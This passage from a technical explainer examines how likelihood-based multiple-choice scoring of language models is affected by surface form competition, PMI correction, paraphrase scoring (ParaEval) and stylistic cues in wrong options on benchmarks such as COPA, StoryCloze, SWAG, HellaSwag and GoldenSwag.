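When every option has the same share, the last term is the same for all of them and the ranking is unaffected. The model loses an item it should have won only if the correct option's share is smaller by a larger factor than its total is greater. With invented probabilities:

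| Answer | All wordings together | Listed wording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | 0.46 | "whirlpool bath", 0.01 | 2% |
| Puddle | 0.025 | "puddle", 0.02 | 80% |

The model gives a bath, across all its wordings, about 18 times the probability of a puddle. "Puddle" still wins because its share of the probability for its meaning is about 37 times as large as the bath answer's share. If the test had listed "bathtub" and "a shallow pool of rainwater", the split would have favored the bath answer instead. Competition between wordings can therefore raise a benchmark score as well as lower it.

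The totals are also hard to determine, because nobody can list every wording of an answer and it is unclear which texts count as wordings of the same answer. A whirlpool bath is a particular kind of bath, so a model that prefers "bathtub" to "whirlpool bath" may be giving a different answer, and arguably a better one.

### COPA Flipped

To test the hypothesis, Holtzman and colleagues scored the same text for every option. COPA allows this because its cause-and-effect pairs can be reversed. In COPA Flipped, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" instead of "The bar closed because", and the tester scores "the bar closed" after each. The scored text has no alternative wording among the options, and its length and prior probability are the same in both cases. The plain sum, the length-normalised score and PMI therefore give the same ranking.

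In the bar example, GPT-3 gives "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 on the original item and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second is therefore about 55 times less probable, although it explains the closing equally well. On the flipped item, "the bar closed" scores about −12 after either time, and the correct answer is chosen in both cases.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason why the plain sum does worse than PMI on COPA. Their accuracy figures for GPT-2 (the four smallest models) and GPT-3 give this only weak support:

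| Parameters | COPA, sum | COPA Flipped | Change | COPA, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0% | 63.2% | +2.2 | 62.8% |
| 350 million | 67.0% | 66.4% | −0.6 | 70.0% |
| 760 million | 69.8% | 70.8% | +1.0 | 69.4% |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0% | 73.0% | +4.0 | 71.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0 | 74.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8% | 76.8% | +1.0 | 77.0% |
| 13 billion | 79.2% | 79.0% | −0.2 | 84.2% |
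| 175 billion | 85.2% | 83.6% | −1.6 | 89.2% |

Flipping the items raises the score at four of the eight model sizes, makes no difference at one and lowers it at three, including the largest. On average it adds 0.7 points, while PMI adds 2.9. If competition were the main problem, the two gains should be similar, since in theory PMI and the flipped test rank the options in the same order. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the flipped sentences are less natural and that "so" and "because" are not exact opposites. They may well be right, but then the experiment mixes the effects of competition and awkward sentences. Even a large gain could not have been attributed to competition alone, because flipping also removes differences in length and prior probability.

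A later experiment avoids the awkward sentences by using models trained on text in reverse. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 2 and 8 billion parameters. Both models in each pair were trained on the same text, one from left to right and the other from right to left. The right-to-left model can start from an answer and score the question that precedes it, so the scored text is again the same for every option. This method beat ordinary length-normalised scoring on four of 11 benchmarks and did worse on the other seven. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39.2 to 45.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA and from 45.0 to 48.4 on OpenBookQA, but fell from 71.6 to 49.2 on HellaSwag and from 68.3 to 56.2 on ARC.

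Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition alone cannot explain these results. The right-to-left models are also slightly worse at predicting text, which may account for some of the losses. The pattern resembles GPT-3's results with PMI, where PMI helped on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA but hurt on HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC. If the options' prior probabilities are more useful on some benchmarks than on others, that would explain both patterns.

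### When other wordings cannot change the answer

The total probability of each answer across all its wordings is unknown, but the tester can bound the resulting error. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the sum of the probabilities of all the listed options, which they call the probability mass on answer choices. Call this sum M, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two highest-ranked options. All other texts together have probability 1 − M.

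In the worst case for the top option, every one of those other texts is a wording of the runner-up. The runner-up's total is then p₂ + (1 − M), which is still too low to win if

1 − M < p₁ − p₂

So competition cannot change the model's answer when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Lower-ranked options need no separate check, because they trail the top option by even more.

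Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.35 instead, the remaining 0.20 could reverse the result, but only if other wordings of "puddle" had over 0.10 more of it than other wordings of "whirlpool bath". A remainder larger than the gap between the options therefore doesn't show that competition between wordings affected the answer.

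With only two options, p₂ cancels and the condition becomes p₁ > 0.5. The derivation assumes that no option is the beginning of another, since their probabilities would then overlap. In the study, this assumption fails for at most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU items, for five of the 500 CommonsenseQA items, and for none of the OpenBookQA items.

The bound rarely helps in the cloze format, the format for which Holtzman and colleagues proposed the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU with one solved example in the prompt. On average the options held between 2.5 and 4.9 per cent of the probability, and the bound ruled out an effect of competition in fewer than 4 per cent of items. Competition could have changed nearly all the other answers, but we can't tell from the bound how many it did change.

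### Listing the options in the prompt

Showing the model the listed wordings is a simple way to move probability onto them. In the hybrid format, the average probability on the options rose to between 58 and 95 per cent, depending on the model. In the letter format it was at least 97 per cent, and the bound ruled out competition in 78 to 100 per cent of items. If competition had been holding the scores down, accuracy should have risen too.

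The table gives the accuracy of six models, all now old, on MMLU with one solved example. Guessing would score 25 per cent. OPT and the GPT-3 models curie and davinci are base models, while the other three had further training.

| Model | Cloze, sum | Cloze, PMI | Hybrid, sum | Hybrid, PMI | Letter, sum | Letter, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
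| curie | 34.2 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 26.4 | 29.7 |
| davinci | 38.5 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 31.6 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1 | 42.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 | 39.9 | 52.9 | 39.8 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

OPT and curie did worst in the letter format, where they assigned almost all their probability to the options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 gained about 20 points from seeing the options. Base models lost more on CommonsenseQA. In the hybrid format, OPT's accuracy on that dataset fell from 57.4 to 35.4 per cent, while the probability it assigned to the options rose from 1.6 to 75.8 per cent. Davinci's accuracy in that format fell from 63.5 to 51.3 per cent.

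Wiegreffe and colleagues also varied the question and the list separately, without solved examples. On MMLU, adding the list to an otherwise empty prompt raised the average probability on the options from 0 to 67 per cent but added only about six points to accuracy. Adding the question raised that probability by only three more points but accuracy by 12. The list mainly identifies the possible answers, and the question mainly changes how probable they are relative to each other.

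These results show that removing competition between wordings is not enough to raise accuracy. Competition may still have lowered accuracy in the cloze format, because listing the options also changes the task. The model has to interpret the list, and in the letter format it must also match content to labels, which weak base models do badly. These added demands could lower accuracy by more than the reduced competition raises it.

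The PMI correction improved every model's accuracy in the cloze format but usually reduced it when the prompt listed the options. FLAN-T5 lost 16 points in the letter format. Most exceptions were on OpenBookQA, where PMI raised OPT's accuracy in the hybrid format from 32.0 to 44.4 per cent. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the prior after a short phrase such as "Answer:", without the list. Including the list in this prompt gave even worse results, possibly because a model can often find the right option without the question by comparing the options, so the correction subtracts useful information.

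They advise testing base models in the cloze format with PMI, and instruction-tuned models with lettered options and no correction. The advice for instruction-tuned models has held up better, because PMI does not help base models on some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag.

### Low probability on the options in recent models

Probability outside the options can belong to answers to a different question, rather than to other wordings of the same answers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Its prompts quote a multiple-choice reading-comprehension question, with answers lettered A to D, and then ask how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. In 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was one of the four letters, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers together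 typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

The tester can still rank the numbers or turn their probabilities into a forecast, and can't see the problem from the result. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted whether a reader's answer was correct no better than chance (AUC 0.49). When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. The same change raised the typical probability on the options to more than one half for all nine models they tested.

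However, the ranking of the options can still be useful when their probability is low. In another test, the models judged whether their own answers were correct, and the tester compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". The combined probability of the two words was typically below one in ten million, but their relative probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. A low combined probability is therefore worth reporting as a warning sign, but a tester still has to check whether the ranking tracks the right answer.

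### Questions that compete for the same answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues further object that PMI replaces competition between wordings with competition between questions. Ranking answers by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by P(x | a), the probability of the question given the answer. The probabilities of all possible questions after a given answer also add up to 1, so if an answer fits many questions, each can have only a small probability. This puts such answers at a disadvantage.

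Suppose the question "What did Anna pour on the plant?" has the options "water" and "weedkiller", and that it makes up one in 1,000 of the questions answered "water" and one in 100 of those answered "weedkiller". PMI then ranks "weedkiller" higher by a factor of ten. But if "water" is 100 times as common an answer overall, it is still ten times as probable as "weedkiller" given the question, so the plain sum ranks "water" higher. Which ranking is better depends on whether the tester wants the score to reflect that people pour water more often.

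An arithmetic test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this competition can matter less than other difficulties. They trained models only on products of two numbers with up to four digits and offered four possible products for each multiplication. The left-to-right model scored each product after the two factors and was right 99.8 per cent of the time. The right-to-left model scored the factors after each product and was right 59.7 per cent of the time. Several pairs of factors can give the same product, so the pairs compete for probability. Giving the model one factor removes this competition, because the other factor can then have only one value, but accuracy rose only to 60.9 per cent. Most of the gap probably arises because division is harder to learn than multiplication.

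### ParaEval: scoring several wordings of each option

The most direct remedy is to score the meaning of an option instead of one wording. *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering* (2021) describes SEQA, an early attempt in which a model writes several plausible answers and each counts as a vote for the options closest to it in meaning. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents ParaEval, which still ranks options by likelihood but scores up to six wordings of each.

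Janeiro and colleagues began by training an English model on a collection of web text and a Spanish model on a machine translation of it, so the two should have the same knowledge. The models' tokenisers fit about the same number of characters into a token. They then tested each model on ARC in its own language. The results below are for models with 1 billion parameters on the easier part of ARC. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

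| Test | English model | Spanish model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Divided by characters | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| Divided by tokens | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Written answers | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |
| Sum, prompt in the model's own language | 71.6% | 67.6% | 4.0 |
| Sum, own language and five solved examples | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.8 |
| ParaEval, own language and five solved examples | 70.4% | 70.7% | −0.3 |

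The English model leads by 5.3 points under the plain sum, but the two models score the same when they write their answers. Neither length normalisation nor PMI removes the gap. Janeiro and colleagues take this as evidence that the likelihood test measures familiarity with the benchmark's phrasing.

However, most of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. The first four tests used the English words "Question" and "Answer" even for the Spanish model and gave no solved examples, whereas the written test gave five examples in each model's own language. Matching the likelihood test to the written test in these two respects reduces the gap from 5.3 to 1.8 points without changing the wording of any option. The written test is also a rough check, because it counts only exact matches and both models fail two thirds of the items.

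To deal with the rest of the gap, Janeiro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase every option, correct and wrong, in short, medium and long forms. They deleted duplicates and any paraphrase that matched a wording of another option. If a₍₀₎ is the original wording and a₍₁₎ to a₍ₖ₎ are the paraphrases, the option's score is

score(a) = the highest of log P(a₍₀₎ | x), log P(a₍₁₎ | x), …, log P(a₍ₖ₎ | x)

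The option with the highest score is the model's answer. The method needs no retraining, but the tester has to process about three times as much text. It could favour the correct option, because Claude also answers each question freely, and the list of wordings includes that answer only if it is correct.

ParaEval reduced the gap on all four benchmarks and at all three model sizes. On MMLU, the gap fell from 3.8 to 0.5 points for models with 3 billion parameters. A comparison within English gave a similar result. Janeiro and colleagues trained another model on English text they had translated into Spanish and back. On the easier part of ARC, it scored 2.3 points below the original English model under the plain sum and 0.1 below under ParaEval. On HellaSwag, a 4.4-point deficit became a 1.3-point lead, so the method can overcorrect.

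Paraphrasing every option raised the smallest English model's accuracy on MMLU from 33.3 to 34.0 per cent, while paraphrasing only the correct option raised it to 62.5. Janeiro and colleagues interpret such large gains as evidence of hidden knowledge, but extra wordings can only raise the correct option's score, and the other options get none. The small gain from paraphrasing every option is the fairer estimate of that knowledge.

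ParaEval also tests the claim that competition makes models look worse. On the easier part of ARC, it turned 102 of the smallest English model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. For the Spanish model the figures were 126 and 124. These three English items show how it happens:

| Correct option | Log-likelihood, original to best wording | Competing wrong option | Log-likelihood, original to best wording | Result |
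|---|---|---|---|---|
| "parasite-host" | −4.2 to −0.5 ("parasitism") | "mutualism" | −3.6, unchanged | Wrong to right |
| "They slow down" | −9.9 to −8.2 ("Their speed decreases") | "They speed up" | −12.5 to −8.1 ("Their speed increases") | Right to wrong |
| "the direction of the motion" | −7.2, unchanged | "the amount of distance traveled during motion" | −20.8 to −4.4 ("distance traveled") | Right to wrong |

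The model got the first item wrong because of an unusual wording, even though it favored the right idea. It had gotten the other two right because the wrong option was badly phrased. ParaEval lowered the English models' scores by about three points on HellaSwag and raised them by about one point on MMLU. A single wording can therefore overstate or understate a model's knowledge.

The last item also shows a limit of the remedy. "Distance traveled" is much shorter than the original, so its higher score partly reflects length. Janeiro and colleagues argue that length is not the main cause, because the shortest option was chosen no more often under ParaEval than in the original test. Some paraphrases also change the content. "Streak test", which replaces "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", names the procedure instead of describing it, so the item now tests knowledge of a technical term.

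Strictly, the hypothesis implies adding the probabilities of an answer's wordings rather than taking the highest score, because the competition-free ranking of Wiegreffe and colleagues compares total probabilities. In practice the two rules give similar results because the most probable wording usually makes up most of the sum. Over three training runs, the smallest English model averaged 70.5 per cent on the easier part of ARC with the highest score and 71.2 per cent with the sum. Averaging the log-likelihoods gave 67.2 per cent and left a gap of 4.8 points to the Spanish model, since one awkward paraphrase can pull down an option that otherwise scores well.

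Wording affects larger models too, though it explains less of the difference between languages. On the harder part of ARC, ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish from 4.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen2.5 72B and from 7.3 to 6.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. These models were not trained on matched text across languages, so part of the remaining gap may be a real difference in what they can do in each language.

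## Wrong options that can be recognised without the question

A badly phrased wrong option can lead a model to pick the correct answer, as "the amount of distance traveled during motion" did before ParaEval reworded it. On some benchmarks, the wrong options share a weakness across thousands of items because the people or programs that produced them wrote differently from the people who wrote the correct ones. A model can then find the right answer without the question, which violates the third assumption, that only someone with the ability tested can reject the wrong options. StoryCloze and HellaSwag, both meant to test common sense, are the best-studied cases.

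### Two endings for each story

A StoryCloze item is a four-sentence story with two possible final sentences. For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016), online workers wrote about 50,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. Other workers then read the first four sentences of 13,500 of these stories and wrote a right and a wrong ending for each. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and be realistic when read alone, so that nobody could reject the wrong one without the story.

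Three more workers then rated every completed story on a three-point scale. An item was kept only if all three gave the top rating to the story with the right ending and the middle rating to the one with the wrong ending. That left 3,742 items, half for development and half for testing. The human score of 100 per cent usually quoted for StoryCloze follows from this selection, which removed the items the raters disagreed on.

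In one item, Karen gets a roommate in her first year of college. The roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The story is the prompt for likelihood ranking. The log-likelihoods below are invented, and the full stop counts as a token.

| Ending | Tokens | After the story | Without the story | Divided by tokens | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
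| Karen became good friends with her roommate. | 8 | −14 | −24 | −1.75 | 10 |
| Karen hated her roommate. | 5 | −13 | −17 | −2.60 | 4 |

The plain sum picks the wrong ending, which is three tokens shorter, and the other two scores pick the right one.

The best system Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried got 58.5 per cent of the test items right, compared with 51.3 per cent for always choosing the first ending. They concluded that any model that did well on the test must have some deeper understanding of stories.

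### Choosing the ending by its style

A year later, a very simple classifier did well without access to the stories. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained it on 3,366 endings from the development items, each labelled right or wrong. Its features were the number of words, sequences of four characters, and sequences of up to five words with each content word replaced by a label such as "noun" or "adjective". The classifier labelled 64.5 per cent of single endings correctly. Given both endings of an item, it chose the right one 72.4 per cent of the time, 2.3 points below the best system of the day.

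Right endings more often contained "and", an adjective or an infinitive, and more often finished with a past-tense verb. Wrong endings tended to start with a name and finish with a noun, and they used more negative words such as "hates". None of these cues is reliable alone. For instance, both of Karen's endings start with her name and finish with "roommate", and only "hated" distinguishes the wrong one.

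The same worker wrote both endings of an item, so differences between writers cannot explain the cues. Schwartz and colleagues attribute them to the writing task itself, and a comparison with the original fifth sentences supports this. Those sentences also make sense, but each was written as part of a whole story. They average 11 words, compared with 8.75 for the right endings and 8.47 for the wrong ones, and a similar classifier could tell original from right endings with 68.5 per cent accuracy. People evidently write differently when they finish someone else's story, and their writing changes again when the ending has to be wrong.

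Better instructions for question writers may help. COPA, the cause-and-effect benchmark, was written under instructions to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the style classifier scored only 53.2 per cent on it, where guessing gives 50. But COPA is also a much smaller dataset, which gives a classifier less to learn from.

StoryCloze's style cues are mainly a problem for systems that train on its items, and they matter less for likelihood ranking than the classifier's 72.4 per cent suggests. The classifier needed thousands of labelled endings to learn which habits go with a wrong answer, and plain likelihood ranking includes no such training. Ranking the endings by the probability GPT-3 gave them without the story did hardly better than guessing. Schwartz and colleagues' small language model, trained on 100,000 of the stories, got 55 per cent from the probability of the ending given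 the story. Dividing by the probability of the ending alone raised this to 67.7 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues proposed the same ratio four years later as a general method, the PMI correction.

### Rebuilding StoryCloze

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to remove the cues. Their endings-only classifier scored 71.5 per cent on the original test. Length, sentiment and sentence complexity together gave only 50.3 per cent, about the same as guessing, while word sequences gave 69.7 per cent. Negation was common in wrong endings. So was the word "pizza", perhaps because a familiar object comes to mind first when a worker needs a wrong one.

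They collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In the first, workers again wrote both endings, but the two now had to stay on the story's subject, differ by at most two words in length and have a similar tone where possible. The endings-only classifier still scored 70.9 per cent. This fits the earlier finding, since the new requirements mostly controlled features that had contributed little.

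In the second, the original fifth sentence served as the right ending, and a worker changed it until the story no longer made sense. The changed sentence had to be sensible when read alone and within three words of the original length, and simply inserting "not" was forbidden. The classifier scored 69.5 per cent on these. After another round of checking by people, the new version had 1,571 test items:

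| System | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best system of the time, which also reads the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Similarity of word meanings between story and ending | 53.9% | 59.4% |

The best system lost almost 17 points and fell below the classifier that ignores the story. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had relied on the cues, and the third row makes it unlikely that the new items are simply harder for every method. But the classifier still scored 64.4 per cent, far too high for a method that never reads the story, so some cues remained, and the researchers did not know which.

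### Adversarial filtering

Another approach is to leave the search for cues to a program. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, call this adversarial filtering. SWAG has 113,000 items made from pairs of consecutive video captions. The model gets the first caption and the subject of the second, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses among four ways to go on. The right one here is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The wrong ones come out of this procedure:

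1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each context. Each context starts with nine of them.
2. The program splits the contexts at random and trains a classifier on 80 per cent of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. On the other 20 per cent, it looks for easy wrong endings, meaning those that the classifier scores below the real one. It replaces two per context with unused endings that get a higher score from the classifier.
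4. The program makes a new random split, trains the classifier again and repeats the replacement until the classifier's accuracy stops falling. For SWAG, accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to near chance.
5. People see the real ending mixed with five of the surviving generated ones. They label each as likely, unlikely or gibberish and pick the best two. The real ending must be one of the two, and any generated ending that they call gibberish or rate best drops out.

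The classifier in SWAG combined four simple models that used features such as length, vocabulary and the order of common words. Zellers and colleagues chose them to detect only stylistic cues. People scored 88 per cent on the finished benchmark, while the best system scored below 60 per cent.

Within months BERT, Google's masked language model, reached 86 per cent. To find out how, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 74.8 per cent. When the words in each ending were also shuffled, it still scored 60.4 per cent. The filter had hidden the cues from four weak classifiers, but BERT was strong enough to detect them.

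They then ran the filtering again with the largest BERT as the classifier. On endings written by SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 per cent, however many endings the program swapped. On endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30 per cent. The text from SWAG's model was so unlike human captions that BERT could tell them apart whichever endings were selected.

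### HellaSwag and the models of 2019

HellaSwag, the second attempt, used GPT to generate the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Its contexts come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Each ending in the WikiHow items is two sentences long. Workers then again replaced generated endings that seemed realistic, and the researchers kept the 70,000 contexts on which the workers agreed best. People scored 95.6 per cent on the final dataset. BERT scored 47.3 per cent, the highest of any model at the time.

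This difficulty depends on the two models that produced it. GPT generated the wrong endings by random sampling, and they contain its mistakes. The filter removed the mistakes that BERT could detect and kept the rest. To test how well a stronger model would do against a weaker filter, Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings with the smaller BERT, which has about a third as many parameters as the larger one. The larger BERT then scored 63 per cent on them.

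Checks by people can also bring cues back, because an ending that a person can easily reject is often one that a classifier can reject too. Before these checks, BERT was right on 25.5 per cent of the video items and people on only 60 per cent, because many generated endings were as good as the real one. After several rounds of replacement, people reached 94 per cent and BERT about 52. Much of BERT's gain is legitimate, since an item with two good answers is not a useful test.

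Unlike StoryCloze's style cues, these traces affect likelihood ranking directly. A better language model gives low probability to wording that a weaker model got slightly wrong, even without training on HellaSwag. This would explain why GPT-3's prior alone did so much better than guessing there.

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually, and proposed that researchers then build a successor with the best generator and classifier available. Researchers have instead kept using the 2019 benchmark. *PerCoR* (2025), which introduces a similar test in Persian, applies a newer filter to HellaSwag. The filter is designed to avoid leaving traces of generated text, and its builders control how hard the wrong options are by searching over up to 30 settings and testing on GPT-4o-mini. This produced one version that was easier than the original and one that was harder, while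 people's accuracy changed only modestly. The builders of such a benchmark can therefore partly choose how hard it is for models.

### HellaSwag without the scene

Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, the part that most testers use, telling it which ending was supposed to be correct. Claude labelled the correct ending as nonsense in 1.5 per cent of items and at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5 per cent. For bad grammar, the figures were 6.1 and 39.4 per cent. Having three wrong endings per item makes a flaw in at least one more likely, but that explains only part of these gaps. Claude also rated a wrong ending as good as the correct one in 21.1 per cent of items, and found grammatical errors in the prompts of 95.7 per cent of the items from video captions. These labels all come from one model, though Edwin Chen, who had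 earlier reviewed 300 items, also estimated that 36 per cent contained errors.

To test whether models need the scene, Chizhov and colleagues removed it and ranked the endings by their average log-likelihood per token. In the video items, they kept the few words that begin the final sentence. For the last row of the table, the model instead saw all four endings in a numbered list and wrote the number of its choice.

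| Model | Correct with the scene | Correct without it | Same choice both times | Same choice expected by coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 86% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

On average, the models kept 68 per cent of their choices when the scene was removed. Replacing the scene with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave a similar result. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the models also repeated many of their wrong choices. Pythia gave the same wrong answer both times on 39 per cent of the items.

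Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the scene plays no decisive role in about 68 per cent of cases, but this is too strong for the larger models. If a model is usually right with the scene and often right without it, its two choices will often match even if it makes them independently. The last column estimates this overlap from the two accuracies, assuming that errors fall evenly on the three wrong endings. For Pythia, the observed agreement is far above the estimate, so its choices depend mostly on the endings. For OLMo's written answers, the agreement is only five points above the estimate.

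Qwen's 62 per cent accuracy without the scene is the more damaging figure, because it is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen reached it by ranking four texts on their own plausibility, which is not common-sense reasoning about a scene.

### GoldenSwag

GoldenSwag is the subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues consider usable. They dropped items if the prompt or correct ending was nonsensical or ungrammatical, if a wrong ending had a grammar error, or if there was more than one good answer. They also dropped items whose endings differed greatly in length, with a stricter limit when the correct ending was the longest. They then removed every remaining item that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the prompt. This left 1,525 of the original 10,042 items.

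On GoldenSwag, the small models scored lower than on HellaSwag and the large ones scored higher. Without the scene, the small models fell below chance. This result follows largely from how the items were selected, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. If the items that a group of models gets right are removed, the same models will do badly on the rest, whatever cues remain. A convincing test needs a model that wasn't used for the filtering.

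Researchers later trained a classifier based on Qwen3-4B to pick answers from the options alone, and found that GoldenSwag's filtering had made the shortcuts in HellaSwag worse. One likely reason is that the filters target endings that are improbable or visibly faulty, while a classifier trained on many items can learn subtler patterns in GPT's prose, just as Schwartz and colleagues' classifier learned the habits of people writing wrong endings.

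The choice of source may also contribute. Since 95.7 per cent of the video items had ungrammatical prompts, fewer than 150 of them can have been kept in GoldenSwag, and at least nine tenths of it must come from WikiHow. Zellers and colleagues had found WikiHow's endings harder to disguise. These average 41 tokens, compared with 13 for the video endings, so the generator has about three times as many chances to make a detectable mistake.

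GoldenSwag has nevertheless begun to replace HellaSwag in some benchmark collections. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a suite of Finnish-language tests, includes 1,000 GoldenSwag items, machine-translated and then corrected by people.

### Giving models only the options

HellaSwag is an extreme case because a machine wrote its wrong options but not its correct ones. People wrote all the options in ARC and MMLU, mostly for real exams. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four models on MMLU, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC with the questions left out. Each prompt gave 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions, and then listed the four options with letters. The model wrote the letter of its choice.

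In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models clearly beat the baseline of always choosing the most frequent letter. Llama 2 70B had the highest score, 58.5 per cent on HellaSwag, and larger models tended to do better. The models may have learned from the solved items what correct options look like, so the results reflect what a model can pick up from a few examples as well as any preference it already had.

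Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations, the first being that the models had memorised the items. They gave the models the question with four copies of the correct option, with four empty options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer, and the models almost never beat the baseline. This result rules out memory of the items in their original order, but the test would not detect a model that had seen the options shuffled.

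The second explanation was that some options look correct in isolation. The models judged each option true or false without seeing the others. To compare this with choosing from four options, the study gave a model 1/n if it accepted n options including the correct one, which is the chance of picking that one from them at random. A model got 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when judging options one at a time than when seeing them together. They must therefore have compared the options, for example by looking for an odd one out. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better with one ending at a time, as expected if the individual endings contain the traces.

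### Inferring the missing question

The third explanation, which credits the models with more ability, is that they infer the question from the options. Someone who reads the options "an ice cube", "a clay brick", "a steel nail" and "a glass bottle" may guess that the question is about melting and choose the ice cube. That requires knowledge of what melts, which the item was meant to test.

Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy was close to that of the options-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and higher for three models on HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, accuracy was higher with the model's own question than with a random question from the same benchmark, so the models used what they had written. The self-written questions and the options-only prompt led to correct answers on some of the same items, with an average Cohen's kappa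 of 0.32 (0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap).

The researchers also read 100 of the questions that Llama 2 had written for ARC, half from items it went on to answer correctly and half from items it got wrong. In the correct half, 43 of the 50 questions had an answer among the options, and about 18 of those (42 per cent) had the same meaning as the original question. None in the other half did. Inferring the question is a weak explanation for the remaining successes, because a person who answered the questions that did not match the original would have chosen the correct option 29.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing.

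The written reasoning of newer models makes it easier to tell whether they inferred the missing question or used a shallow trick. In one case from the later study by Balepur and colleagues, the models succeeded because one option stood out from the rest, a flaw that exam writers are usually advised to avoid. The models no longer succeeded once the researchers fixed the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, makes this a routine check. A model answers from the options alone and guesses the missing question. A second prompt then checks whether the guess matches the original, or whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original too.

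Likelihood ranking in the cloze format scores each option separately, so the model cannot infer the question from what the options have in common. When Qwen2.5 ranks HellaSwag's endings correctly without the scene, the advantage must therefore come from the text of each ending. Some of that advantage may reflect knowledge of the world, as with any prior, but an ending that is impossible in itself is much easier to detect than one that does not fit the scene.

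A second reply to the options-only results, which applies to every format, is that a model that can pick the right option without the question may still use the question when it is there. The HellaSwag figures support this for large models. Qwen2.5 32B got 63 per cent of the items it had missed without the scene right when the scene was included. The figure was 82 per cent for OLMo's written answers, but only 22 per cent for Pythia 1B. Choice sensitivity in the cloze format, as measured by Cho and colleagues, also fell as models grew.

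If a model gets an item right both with and without the question, that is therefore no evidence that it ignores the question or that it understands it. Qwen2.5 32B does this on 60 per cent of HellaSwag's items. Balepur and colleagues recommend replacing the guessing rate with the options-only score as the baseline, so Qwen's score of 84 per cent would be compared with 62 per cent instead of 25. The position paper *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) also recommends that benchmark builders use the rubrics that guide professional exam writers.

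## How the choice of wrong options changes the score

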